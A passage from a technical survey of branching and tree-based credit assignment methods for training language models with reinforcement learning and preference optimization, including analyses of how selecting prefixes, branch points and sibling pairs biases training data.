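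GRPO and BPO may not have used exactly the same amount of compute. GRPO used eight attempts per task, while BPO's usual setting of four branch points with four siblings each produces 13. He and colleagues mention discarding some of these to equalise the numbers, but generating the discarded attempts still took compute. Extra sampling probably doesn't explain BPO's gain, though. Without branching, 13 attempts per task gave 62.4% on WebShop, only 0.3 points more than GRPO with eight.

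Larger groups also did better than pairs. With about 13 attempts in total, 12 branch points with two siblings each reached 64.8% on WebShop, while four branch points with four siblings each reached 67.8%. This contradicts the paper's theory, which favours pairs at as many branch points as possible. One possible reason is that 12 branch points have to include steps where the model's choice of action is nearly certain.

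The choice of which steps to branch at mattered about as much. Success was 67.8% with the highest-entropy steps, 64.5% with random ones and 60.8% with the lowest-entropy ones. The entropy comes from a single token, so it could also be high where the model is only choosing between two ways to begin a sentence. This seems to have done little harm, since choosing branch points with a separate value network raised success only to 68.4%.

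### One tree or several

Sibling branches share their beginning, so a tree explores fewer openings than the same number of independent attempts. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that answer questions by searching a fixed local copy of Wikipedia. Searching doesn't change the copy, so the transcript is enough to restore the state.

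The Tree-GRPO method starts M independent attempts, picks N random steps in each, and generates a new continuation from each of those steps. This produces M(N + 1) finished attempts. A new continuation takes about half as much compute as a full attempt, so the total is roughly equivalent to M(1 + N/2) full attempts.

In a test with a budget of about four full attempts per question, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on independent attempts averaged 31.8% on four sets of questions that require several searches. Training on one tree with five branches gave 33.6%, and training on two trees with two branches each gave 36.8%. Both tree designs produce six finished attempts, so the second start appears to be worth about three points. (The single tree also costs slightly less, 3.5 full attempts instead of 4.)

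Ji and colleagues used about four times the budget to try four designs that each produce 24 attempts. Accuracy was 35.3% with two trees, 37.3% with four, 36.5% with six and 36.1% with eight, compared with 33.9% for 16 independent attempts. Differences of a point or so may come from variation between runs, since doubling the number of independent attempts from four to eight lowered the average from 31.8% to 31.4%.

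Tree-GRPO adds two scores for each attempt, one relative to its own tree and one relative to all attempts at the question. With two trees of three attempts each, training collapsed when it used only the within-tree score. Using only the score across all attempts gave 33.8%, compared with 36.8% for the sum. Three pass-or-fail results make a noisy baseline, and comparing attempts within a tree doesn't measure the quality of their shared opening. With seven attempts per tree, training on the within-tree score alone no longer collapsed and gave 34.6%.

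Branching at random tokens instead of between complete steps lowered the average to 22.2%, well below the average for independent attempts. Ji and colleagues suggest that a branch in the middle of a step has no clear purpose and breaks up the action that should receive credit. The result doesn't rule out branching at carefully chosen tokens.

### The connection to step-level DPO

Ji and colleagues also prove that comparing attempts within a tree resembles DPO on single steps. They assume that a prefix has only two possible continuations, one that succeeds, with probability p, and one that fails. Both methods then change the model in the direction

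w × [∇ log p − ∇ log(1 − p)],

and differ only in the weight w. For the comparison within a tree, w = p(1 − p). For DPO it is 1 − p, if β = 1 and the reference model is left out, as in their derivation.

If the successful continuation has a probability of 0.1, its weight is 0.09 when the model learns from its own fresh samples and 0.9 when it learns from a stored preference pair. The model seldom samples the success, so on average it learns little from it, while a stored pair always includes the success.

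The shared direction follows almost directly from the assumption that there are only two continuations. Probability can then move only from one to the other, so every method that favours the successful one must move it the same way. Real steps have many possible continuations, so the methods can differ in direction as well as weight.

### Training the last turn first

A good early action can look bad because the model makes mistakes later, just as setting up an equation looked worse than listing cases for the model that was weak at algebra.

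RTPO therefore trains the turns of an episode in reverse:

1. The model runs one episode while a program saves the environment before each turn.
2. The program restores the state before the last turn. The model samples several siblings, and an update trains it on that turn alone.
3. The program goes back one turn. The updated model writes new siblings for that turn and continues each to the end.
4. This repeats until the first turn.

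The model doesn't train on the original episode, which only supplies the saved states. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the best policy if, among other conditions, the model's behaviour in later turns stays fixed while it learns an earlier one. In practice a single set of weights produces every turn, so an update for an early turn can also change the model's behaviour in later ones. Sampling the siblings for each turn also can't start until the previous update is finished, which limits how much sampling can run in parallel.

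Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a calculation tool and web search. Its average score on eight tests was 61.7% with RTPO, 53.7% with GRPO, and 57.7% with SeeUPO, an earlier method that also trains turn by turn. RTPO's lead over GRPO was therefore 8.0 points. The paper reports a 21.5% improvement over GRPO, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' relative gains over the untrained model. On the question-answering tests, the model trained with RTPO also searched more often, making 1,480 tool calls compared with 507 for SeeUPO.

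Part of RTPO's lead seems to come from training on the exact text that was in the model's context. When Li and colleagues gave every method the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics tests, compared with 78.2% for ARPO, another branching method, and 74.7% for Tree-GRPO. Two of the four tests have only 30 questions each, so RTPO's one-point lead over ARPO is weak evidence that it assigns credit better.

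A separate experiment compared fresh continuations with old ones from the start of training, which were reweighted to account for changes in the model. On three web research tests with 403 questions in all, fresh continuations raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 64. On HLE, which has 2,096 questions, the number fell slightly, from 261 to 254.

### Finding shared states after sampling

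Forking requires control over the environment and usually extra sampling. Some methods look instead for states that ordinary attempts happen to share.

Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, merge a group of answers to the same question into a tree of common openings. They estimate the value of an opening as the average reward of the answers that begin with it. Their method, TEMPO, adds the change in value at each token to the usual GRPO score:

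Aᵢ,ₜ = [rᵢ − mean(r) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] / std(r).

Suppose four answers to the ticket problem begin with the same line. Three continue with the correct step A, and two of those reach the right answer. The fourth continues with the mistaken step B and fails. The shared line has a value of 0.5, which rises to 0.67 at step A and falls to 0 at step B. The corrections before scaling are therefore +0.17 for A and −0.5 for B.

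The value changes only where answers diverge, so in a group of G answers, at most G − 1 tokens of any one answer receive a correction. Tran and colleagues still report sizeable gains without extra sampling. On MATH, Qwen3-1.7B reached 87.0% with TEMPO versus 82.4% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B reached 91.0% versus 87.6%.

Answers usually share only a short opening, since even if two answers have a 90% chance of agreeing at each token, only 0.5% of pairs will share their first 50 tokens. *LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) proves that matches can only become rarer with depth, so a method that branches wherever most answers match will tend to select stock opening phrases. LEAF instead first chooses at most two positions where the model wrote an improbable token, then groups the answers that are identical up to each position.

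LEAF was tested on models that answer questions about speech and translate it, with eight answers per prompt. At 85% of the positions examined, at least two answers shared a prefix and received different rewards. LEAF beat GRPO in every matched comparison, by 1.9 to 8.7 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

These conditions favour the method. About 90% of the usable matches came within the first 14 to 39 tokens, depending on the task and model. That range covers much of the answer to a spoken question, which is often only 20 or 30 tokens long, but it would cover only the introduction to a long mathematical solution. Gerogiannis and colleagues leave open whether long reasoning contains enough useful matches.

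### The same page after different histories

Two attempts by an agent can reach the same state after diverging, since different clicks may lead to the same page, whereas two texts that have diverged can never share a prefix again. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) therefore groups actions that start from the same environment state. In an example from WebShop, two attempts repeatedly reach the same page of search results. Comparing what followed each action ranks clicking the first item above clicking the second, and both above moving to the next page. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a step receives no learning signal from this comparison if its state occurs only once.

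Verma uses matched pages to build DPO pairs from recorded web episodes. A guardrail program marks each action as a pass or a fail. Another program then groups actions with the same web address, page content and goal, and pairs every pass with every fail in the group. In Verma's example, the goal calls for a high priority, so setting the priority field to "High" is preferred and setting it to "Low" is rejected.

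Answers that branch from a shared text prefix have the same history up to that point, but agents matched because they are on the same page may have different histories. *PGPO*'s implementation (2026), for example, treats two states as the same if their current observations are identical strings. Suppose one shopping agent has just reached a page of results, while another has already opened the first item, found that it is the wrong size and come back. If the second agent now picks the second item and succeeds, the comparison credits that click with a success that also depended on the earlier inspection. The first agent has less reason to skip the first item. The page may also hide other differences, such as a form that only one of the agents completed earlier.

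*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing ordinary page groups with groups of steps whose histories also matched. The advantages from page groups were noticeably biased, though less than whole-episode scores were. Using only steps with matching histories would remove this bias, but such steps were rare and their groups were small.

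Their method scores each step in several groups, one for each value of k, whose members share the current state and the previous k states. It then averages the scores with weights proportional to (k + 1)^α. With α = 1 and k running from 0 to 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the closest matches count most. Including the looser groups reduces noise but leaves some bias, because those groups still mix different histories.

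A hidden history matters more when the label comes from the final outcome, which reflects everything the agent did before and after the matched page. Verma's guardrail checks the action itself, and "Low" is the wrong priority however the agent reached the form. But the training prompt contains only the page and the goal, so if an action failed because of something the agent had omitted earlier, the pair would wrongly label it a bad response to the page.

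Matching is most useful for records of systems that nobody can rewind. When a program can restore a snapshot, forking gives siblings the same history and lets researchers choose where to branch.

### Branching a conversation

In the conversations that Anthropic collected in 2022, people chose between two replies and continued only from the one they chose, so the data don't show where the other reply would have led. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) continues the conversation from both replies in a pair by having a language model play the user, since a program can return a model to any point in the conversation.

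Their method, REFUEL, first simulates a conversation of up to five turns. It then returns to a random turn, has the model write a second reply and continues with the simulated user to the same length. A reward model scores both complete conversations. If R and R′ are the two scores, the loss is

L = ( (1/η) [ log π(y | s)/πold(y | s) − log π(y′ | s)/πold(y′ | s) ] − (R − R′) )².

Here s is the conversation up to the branch point, y and y′ are the two replies, πold is the model that wrote them, and η controls the size of the update. The first term is the DPO margin with β = 1/η and πold as the reference model. DPO uses only which conversation scored higher, while REFUEL trains the margin to equal the difference in score. Each score depends partly on chance in the later turns, but the margin that minimises the squared error is the average difference in score, which is the difference in value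 between the replies.

REFUEL, which uses the size of the score difference, can favour a different reply from training only on which reply won. Suppose reply A usually leads to a conversation that scores 0.1 higher than the one after reply B, but a quarter of the time it confuses the user and the conversation scores 0.7 lower. A wins 75% of the comparisons, so training on winners favours A. The average difference is 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.7 = −0.1, so REFUEL favours B.

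Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's, using 500 opening prompts. The table gives the trained model's win rate. Because REBEL and REFUEL use the same kind of loss, comparing them can separate the effect of having the current model generate the conversation before the branch from the effect of training on every turn instead of only the last.

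| Training | Earlier conversation | Trained turns | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | From a dataset | Last | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | From a dataset | Any | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | From the current model | Last | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | From the current model | Any | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

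Each change adds about 2.5 points to the average. The benefit appears in later turns, as expected if the model has learned to plan ahead or to cope with its own earlier replies. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences at individual turns are uncertain. The trained model also did better than Llama-3.1-70B on turns four and five, although the larger model had a higher average of 61.2%.

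Llama-3.1-70B played the user in both training and testing, so these results don't show how well the model would do with people. The value of a reply depends on who answers it. A real user might lose patience with a clarifying question that the simulated user answers politely, and the reply that did better in simulation would then be the worse one. The simulation also fixes the number of turns in advance, so the simulated user has to keep talking even if a reply settles the matter immediately.

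A second experiment took the user's messages from existing dialogues. On Anthropic's dialogues, in which people had written the user's messages, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, while the best version of REBEL won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, which also supplied the prompts for the first experiment, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. But the user's messages didn't depend on the model's replies, so if the model asked a clarifying question, the next message wouldn't answer it. This setup therefore can't measure whether asking was a good idea.

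## How choosing prefixes and branches biases the data

A shared prefix removes differences that arise before the branch, but the rules that decide which comparisons enter the training data can still bias it. These rules apply at five points. A method filters questions and prefixes, chooses where to branch, chooses which siblings to pair, often steers the sampling towards particular siblings, and then trains on stored pairs while the model changes. Frauen and colleagues note that developers often collect preference data selectively, since some responses are more likely than others to reach an annotator.

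The rules for choosing prefixes and branches can bias the data in two ways. They can make the mix of states in training differ from the mix the model encounters in use, even if every label is correct. They can also produce wrong labels that mark the worse step as better. Reweighting can correct a skewed mix of prefixes, but correcting wrong labels requires a more accurate measurement of which step is better.

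### Filtering questions and prefixes

Step-DPO branches only from failed answers. To see how this can bias the data, suppose that 90% of a model's half-finished solutions are clean and 10% are muddled. Clean ones succeed 90% of the time and muddled ones 20%. Stopping to check the work raises the success rate of muddled solutions to 40% but lowers that of clean ones to 85%, because the model sometimes reaches its token limit.

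Checking every time would lower the success rate by 2.5 points across all prefixes, but raise it by about 7 points across the prefixes of failed answers, 47% of which are muddled. Every label is correct for its own prefix. A model that can distinguish clean work from muddled work will learn to check only when it helps, but one that can't may learn to check everywhere.

The same filter produces wrong labels if the failed attempt is also used to score its own steps. Suppose a program branches only from failures and includes the failed attempt among the siblings when it computes leave-one-out scores. That attempt's reward is always zero because of the filter. In the earlier example with good and bad prefixes, the good prefix has a value of 0.8 and step a has an advantage of +0.1, but a failed attempt that took step a would get an average score of −0.8. He and colleagues avoid this problem by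 branching from the first episode whether or not it succeeded. A method that needs failures can use them to choose the prefix and then sample a new continuation after the original step, which requires at least one extra rollout per branch point.

Requiring at least one success similarly discards many prefixes with low success rates. With eight rollouts per prefix, this rule keeps 34% of prefixes whose true success rate is 5% and nearly all of those at 50%. The prefixes it keeps from the 5% group have an average estimated success rate of 15%. New rollouts would correct that estimate but would not restore the discarded prefixes.

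Abdin and colleagues use only questions that the model answers correctly 20 to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones. This saves a lot of sampling, but it also leaves the pivotal-token pairs with almost nothing from questions the model nearly always fails.

Importance weights can restore the original mix. In the example with muddled work, 1,000 attempts produce 170 failures, 90 after clean work and 80 after muddled work. Weighting each prefix by one divided by its chance of passing the filter gives the clean prefixes a weight of 10 and the muddled ones 1.25, which restores the nine-to-one ratio. The unequal weights add noise, so the 170 prefixes are only about as informative as 110 equally weighted ones. Computing the weights also requires each prefix's failure rate, and no weight can recover a kind of prefix that the filter always drops.

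Keeping all sampled answers, right or wrong, is simpler, and Ko and colleagues did this in their main study of cliff tokens. Only 358 of the 1,610 answers contained a cliff, so most yielded no branch point. No one seems to have directly tested whether pairs from all answers train a better model than the same number of pairs from failures.

### Branch points that are only noise

Pivotal Token Search and the cliff test both look for tokens where the estimated success rate jumps, but estimates can also jump by chance. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.5 and a program estimates it from 16 rollouts before a token and 16 after. The two estimates differ by 0.2 or more 22% of the time, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag a token that changed nothing in 22% of such comparisons. With 64 rollouts before and 64 after, this falls to 3%.

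Abdin and colleagues write that their search finds only pivotal tokens. This is true if the search uses exact success rates, but not if it estimates them from a small number of rollouts.

Scanning makes the problem worse because real jumps are rare. Suppose 20 tokens out of 1,000 move the true success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 or back, and the rate stays at 0.5 around the others. A scan with 16 rollouts per position flags about 17 of the real jumps and 211 of the other tokens. If the program then samples 64 fresh rollouts on each side of every flagged token and requires a jump of 0.2 in the same direction, the 17 real jumps remain, along with about 3 false ones. The two stages take at most 45,000 rollouts, compared with 64,000 for a scan that uses 64 rollouts at every position.

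The second stage works only if its rollouts are new, because pooling them with the first set would carry over some of the luck that got the token flagged. Abdin and colleagues report that it works well to reuse the search's rollouts as a source of tokens for the pairs. That reuse is harmless, but if the outcomes of those rollouts also decided the labels, the same lucky result would count twice.

A significance test requires larger jumps where the estimates are noisier. Under the test that Ko and colleagues use, a token has about a 0.3% chance of being wrongly counted as a cliff if the true success rate stays at 0.5. An answer with 200 such tokens would contain 0.6 false cliffs on average, and the researchers found 0.44 cliffs per answer. Most of those cliffs could still be real, because chance drops of this size are much rarer when the success rate is near 0 or 1. The researchers also confirmed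 a large average drop for some models by sampling fresh continuations.

Raising the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 would make false cliffs about 40 times rarer at a rate of 0.5. When Ko and colleagues tried this, the number of cliffs fell from 709 to 202. They went back to 0.1 because the stricter test missed many tokens that clearly led to failure. Fresh rollouts for the 709 candidates would probably have separated real cliffs from false ones better than either threshold.

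Another approach is to choose branch points without looking at outcomes. He et al. use the entropy of the next token. They decided against using disagreement among a value network's predictions, because early in training that disagreement partly reflects the network's own errors. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ranking by entropy may still put most branches on a few attempts or on neighbouring positions, and adds a rule that spreads them out.

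The entropy ranking in BPO, the method from He and colleagues, also depends slightly on outcomes, because it ranks steps only after the episode ends. If the action at one step leads to a long episode, later high-entropy steps may push that step out of the ranking. The original continuations that remain then have slightly lower entropy than a typical continuation from the same states. The proof that BPO's scores are unbiased takes the branch point as given, so it doesn't cover this bias. Replacing the original episode with a fresh sibling would remove the bias but would require one more rollout per branch point.

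Random branch points avoid both problems, but they did worse than high-entropy ones in BPO's experiments and barely better than ordinary training in GPO's.

### The best and worst of several siblings

Many methods pair the siblings with the highest and lowest estimated values. Suppose eight siblings all succeed half the time and each gets 16 rollouts. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.125, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 2.85 standard errors, or about 0.36. The table gives this gap for different numbers of equally good siblings. These figures are calculated from the normal approximation, not measured in experiments.

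| Siblings | 16 rollouts each | 64 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Adding siblings without adding rollouts therefore makes the selected pair look more decisive, even when the siblings are equally good. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies the same effect in beam search and traces the idea to 1993 work by Thrun and Schwartz on learning systems that repeatedly take the maximum of noisy value estimates.

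In practice siblings differ somewhat in true value. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true values have a standard deviation s and the estimates add independent noise with standard deviation e, the best-looking of K candidates is overstated on average by

(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ, with h² = s² / (s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.42 for eight. With s = 0.1 and e = 0.125, h² is 0.39. The best and worst of eight siblings would then appear 0.46 apart, but their true values would differ by only 0.18.

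Hu and Tang tested the formula on prompts instead of reasoning steps. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task, producing four versions at a time, and the researchers scored the versions on 600 held-out questions. When they picked the winner using 16 other questions, its advantage over the average version on the held-out questions was 1% to 51% of its advantage on those 16, depending on the setting. The formula's predictions matched the observed ratios fairly closely.

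They also tried *shrinkage*, which multiplies the measured advantage by an estimate of h². With 16 questions, this brought the winners' average advantage to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. Shrinkage needs no extra sampling, but it can't change which sibling wins, because it multiplies all the siblings' advantages at a prefix by the same number. It would help a loss that uses the size of the gap, such as Step-APO, or a rule that discards small gaps, but not ordinary DPO on the best and worst siblings.

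Running new rollouts for the selected pair helps check its label. Scoring eight siblings with 16 rollouts each takes 128 rollouts, and retesting the best and worst takes 32 more, an increase of 25%. If the two are equally good, the second comparison is as likely to reverse their order as to confirm it. Requiring the same winner to lead by at least 4 successes out of 16 in the new rollouts would keep 11% of equally good pairs and 87% of pairs with true success rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

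Hu and Tang's results make it less certain that this remedy improves training. They tested a rule that chooses the best prompt rewrite on half of the questions and adopts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. Over whole runs, the rule did no better than adopting whatever scored highest. However, splitting the questions leaves fewer for choosing the winner, and their loops reused the same questions in every round. Fresh rollouts for a branched pair avoid both problems, but they use compute that could have gone into more pairs.

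After many rounds, the final prompt's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Another option is to smooth the labels, which makes the loss aim for a smaller margin. The probability given to the winner has to account for how the pair was selected. With a gap of 0.36 and 16 rollouts each, a calculation that ignores the selection would give the winner a probability of about 98%, but the right probability is 50% because the eight siblings are equally good. Basing the smoothing on fresh rollouts would avoid this mistake. The visit-count smoothing that Xie and colleagues applied to their search trees does not correct for it, because the search sends more visits to steps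 that got lucky early.

Correcting the bias isn't always worthwhile. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, found that correcting a winner's estimate helps most when the options are nearly tied. When one option is clearly better, the bias is already small and the correction mainly adds variance. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) deliberately leaves the bias uncorrected. It rewards a set of solution ideas by the highest estimated success rate among them, because this reward was more informative in its setting. Dividing a fixed number of rollouts among more ideas increases the bias.

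### When accurate labels still depend on what was compared

The choice of siblings can affect the result even without noise. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, every pair has its own ideal DPO margin, and comparing some pairs more often than others doesn't change the optimum for a fully flexible model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for more general preferences, how often each pair is compared can change the optimum.

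They mainly analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that fits the margin by squared error. For one prompt, its optimum is

π(i) ∝ πref(i) × exp( b Σⱼ μ(j) P(i, j) ),

where P(i, j) is the probability that raters prefer option i to option j, μ(j) is how often j appears in comparisons, and b sets how far the model can move from the reference. The sum is the average win rate of option i against whatever the sampling supplies.

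Suppose raters prefer step A to step B 60% of the time and A to step C 60% of the time, but prefer B to C 95% of the time. If all three appear equally often, and a step's comparison with itself counts as a tie, A's average win rate is 0.57 and B's is 0.62, so IPO moves the model towards B. If C makes up only 10% of the sample and A and B share the rest equally, A's average is higher, at 0.56 to B's 0.50. A method that always includes an obviously terrible sibling may therefore favour the step that beats that sibling most reliably over a step that raters prefer to every alternative.

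Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling rule always puts such an overall winner first, although for each set of preferences with a winner, some rule does. IPO avoids this problem when preferences strengthen consistently along a ranking, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. Labels based on one rollout per sibling meet that condition, but judgements by people or models may not. Even when sampling doesn't change the ranking, sampling more of the top options can widen the gaps between them and make the trained model's outputs less varied.

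### Siblings the model would rarely write

Search methods and hindsight hints steer sampling towards steps that look likely to succeed. If the model continues normally after such a step, the outcome is still a fair sample of the step's value, so steering alone does not make the label wrong. But steering does change the average that a reinforcement learning method compares each sibling against.

In the ticket problem, the model writes the correct step A 75% of the time. If a program supplies A and B equally often, the average success rate is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and A's estimated advantage is +0.4 instead of +0.2. Weighting each sample by the model's probability divided by the sampling probability (1.5 for A and 0.5 for B) restores the average to 0.7.

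For preference pairs, the bigger limitation is that training may not make a rare step much more likely. Suppose the model's usual steps succeed 70% of the time, and a guided search finds one that succeeds 90% of the time but that the model writes only 1% of the time. The pair is correct and useful, but with Bradley-Terry labels and β = 0.1, the DPO optimum raises the rare step's probability to only about 7%.

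TriGRPO, the method from Zhao and colleagues, takes its hints from successful attempts in the same round of training. When one attempt reaches a state that a successful attempt at the same task has already visited, and the two take different actions there, a program copies the state and inserts the action from the successful attempt. The model then continues on its own. The original attempt also continues, and its outcome isn't known when the branch begins, so the comparison between the original and the branch doesn't depend on selecting failures.

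On ALFWorld, the program can add branches to a task only after the first success, and it stops adding them once the number of successes reaches half the number of starting attempts. The branches therefore come from tasks of intermediate difficulty for the current model. Zhao and colleagues train the model to imitate the inserted action and use reinforcement learning only for what the model wrote itself. This avoids treating the inserted action as the model's own choice, although one earlier success may be weak evidence that the action is worth imitating.

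The historical averages used as a baseline exclude guided branches, but the average for the current task includes them. If one of four ordinary attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, but adding two successful guided branches raises it to 0.5. The ordinary failures then fall further below the average than they would have without the hints.

The model gets no hints when it is tested. On 40 ALFWorld tasks that the initial model never solved in 64 tries, it succeeded 70.6% of the time after TriGRPO and 38.1% after GRPO, so the benefit extended to tasks well outside the middle range of difficulty. Guided branching was only part of the reason. In a separate experiment, removing the score for guided branches lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 89.8%, while removing the historical baseline, which uses only ordinary attempts, lowered it to 81.9%. These scores are also subject to a winner's curse,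 since each is the best of 31 checkpoints on the same 128 test tasks. This applies to every method, so it inflates the scores more than the differences between them.

Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, build a correction for guided sampling into the training method. Their agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and the training data include the reference answers. The procedure is:

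1. The model completes several attempts.
2. After each turn, a program measures δ, the change in the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer.
3. The program returns to the state before a turn with a large fall in δ. The model writes two alternative turns, and the program carries out both.
4. The program picks one of the two with probability proportional to exp(δ), and the model continues from it to the end.

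In one example, the pages retrieved so far don't make clear which team the Miami Heat beat in the 2012 basketball finals. The original attempt guesses the San Antonio Spurs and fails. Its sibling searches again, finds that the opponent was the Oklahoma City Thunder, and succeeds.

Sampling favours high scores, so the credit calculation weights each sibling in proportion to 1/exp(δ). Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of two turns that the model writes equally often, with scores of 1 and 3. Sampling in proportion to the scores picks them 25% and 75% of the time, and weights of 2 and 2/3 make their contributions equal again.

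An exact correction multiplies the selected turn's result by the candidates' average score and divides it by the selected turn's own score. The algorithm instead normalises the inverse scores among the siblings kept in the tree. These siblings include the original turn, which the score-based draw did not select. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that normalising generally introduces bias in small samples.

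Inverse-score weighting can leave half of the bias in place, even when the scores are exact. Suppose two equally likely turns lead to success 25% and 75% of the time, so the prefix has a value of 0.5, and the program branches only after the worse turn. A plain average over the siblings gives 0.58, because the program tries again after a bad first turn but not after a good one. Inverse-score weighting lowers this to 0.54.

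The researchers compared several combinations of branching and credit rules with Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

| Branch points | Inverse-score credit | Entropy-based credit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest falls in δ | 51.8% | 49.6% |
| High entropy | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Random | 49.0% | Not reported |

The correction seems to matter more when δ guides the sampling, as the theory predicts. But each result comes from a single run. In a separate test of the full method, accuracy on HotpotQA had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs, so the gain of 2.2 points could easily be chance. Training took 9 to 11% longer than with the entropy-based method, and the approach works only where the training data contain a reference answer.

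### Prefixes the model no longer reaches

Stored pairs begin from prefixes that an earlier version of the model wrote. If training reduces the probability of the mistaken step B in the ticket problem from 25% to 2%, B will be more than ten times as common in the stored prefixes as in the model's current answers. Pairs that continue after B may still be labeled correctly, but they teach the model about a state it now seldom reaches. Labels can also go out of date, because they reflect how well the old model continued after each step.

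Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, offer indirect evidence that a pair's usefulness depends on the model. They took 5,000 whole-answer pairs and two small models, and scored each pair by estimating how training on it would affect the loss on a separate validation set. They then continued training on the pairs with the lowest, middle or highest third of scores. The lowest third made performance on new pairs worse, and the highest third lowered the loss at first but later raised it, apparently because the model overfitted. Only the middle third improved performance steadily, so choosing the pairs with the most extreme scores was a mistake here too.

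Computing these estimates for 5,000 pairs took about three hours for one model and ten for the other, while an approximation took two to five minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that selecting 50 to 64% of the data with this approximation raised win rates by an average of 13.58% compared with using all of it. A branching method could use a similar score to detect when stored pairs have stopped being useful, but not to check whether their labels are still correct.

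In principle, importance weights can correct for old prefixes as well. The weight of a prefix is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, which equals the product of the same ratio at each step. Suppose each step's ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. After 10 steps, 1,000 weighted prefixes are as informative as about 680 equally weighted ones. After 100 steps, they are as informative as about 20, because a few prefixes dominate the training. Importance weights therefore suit short prefixes and small changes to the model.

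Sampling new prefixes from the current model avoids these weights and also updates the labels, but every round requires new rollouts. In the experiments with STAIR, three rounds with new trees gave much better resistance to harmful requests than one round with all the prompts, which suggests that the extra rollouts can be worthwhile.

Repeated refreshing also risks concentrating the model on a single option. Chen and colleagues model a process in which each round draws a share λ of its comparisons from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model is a mixture, with weight α on the current model and the rest on a fixed one. When preferences follow a consistent ranking, the model becomes more concentrated on the top option as bλ/(1 − α) increases. If the reference is always the current model (α = 1), the probability of the top option approaches 100%.

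If raters' preferences among three options run in a circle, the model can instead keep cycling among them. When each preference has a probability of 1/2 + a, this happens if

α² + a²b²λ²/3 > 1.

With a = 0.2, α = 0.9 and all comparisons from the current model, cycling begins once b exceeds about 3.8. Taking half of the comparisons from a fixed source doubles that threshold. Chen and colleagues applied their update equation to thousands of small preference tables built from human ratings and found that cycling and concentration increased as α or bλ increased. They simulated the equation for whole answers and did not train any language models.

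In a mathematics problem, a developer wants the model to concentrate on the right step, but this makes later branching less informative. Once the model writes one step 99% of the time, only 8% of sets of eight siblings contain an alternative. New rounds then need more siblings or guided sampling to find a comparison at that prefix, or must move to prefixes where the model's next step still varies.
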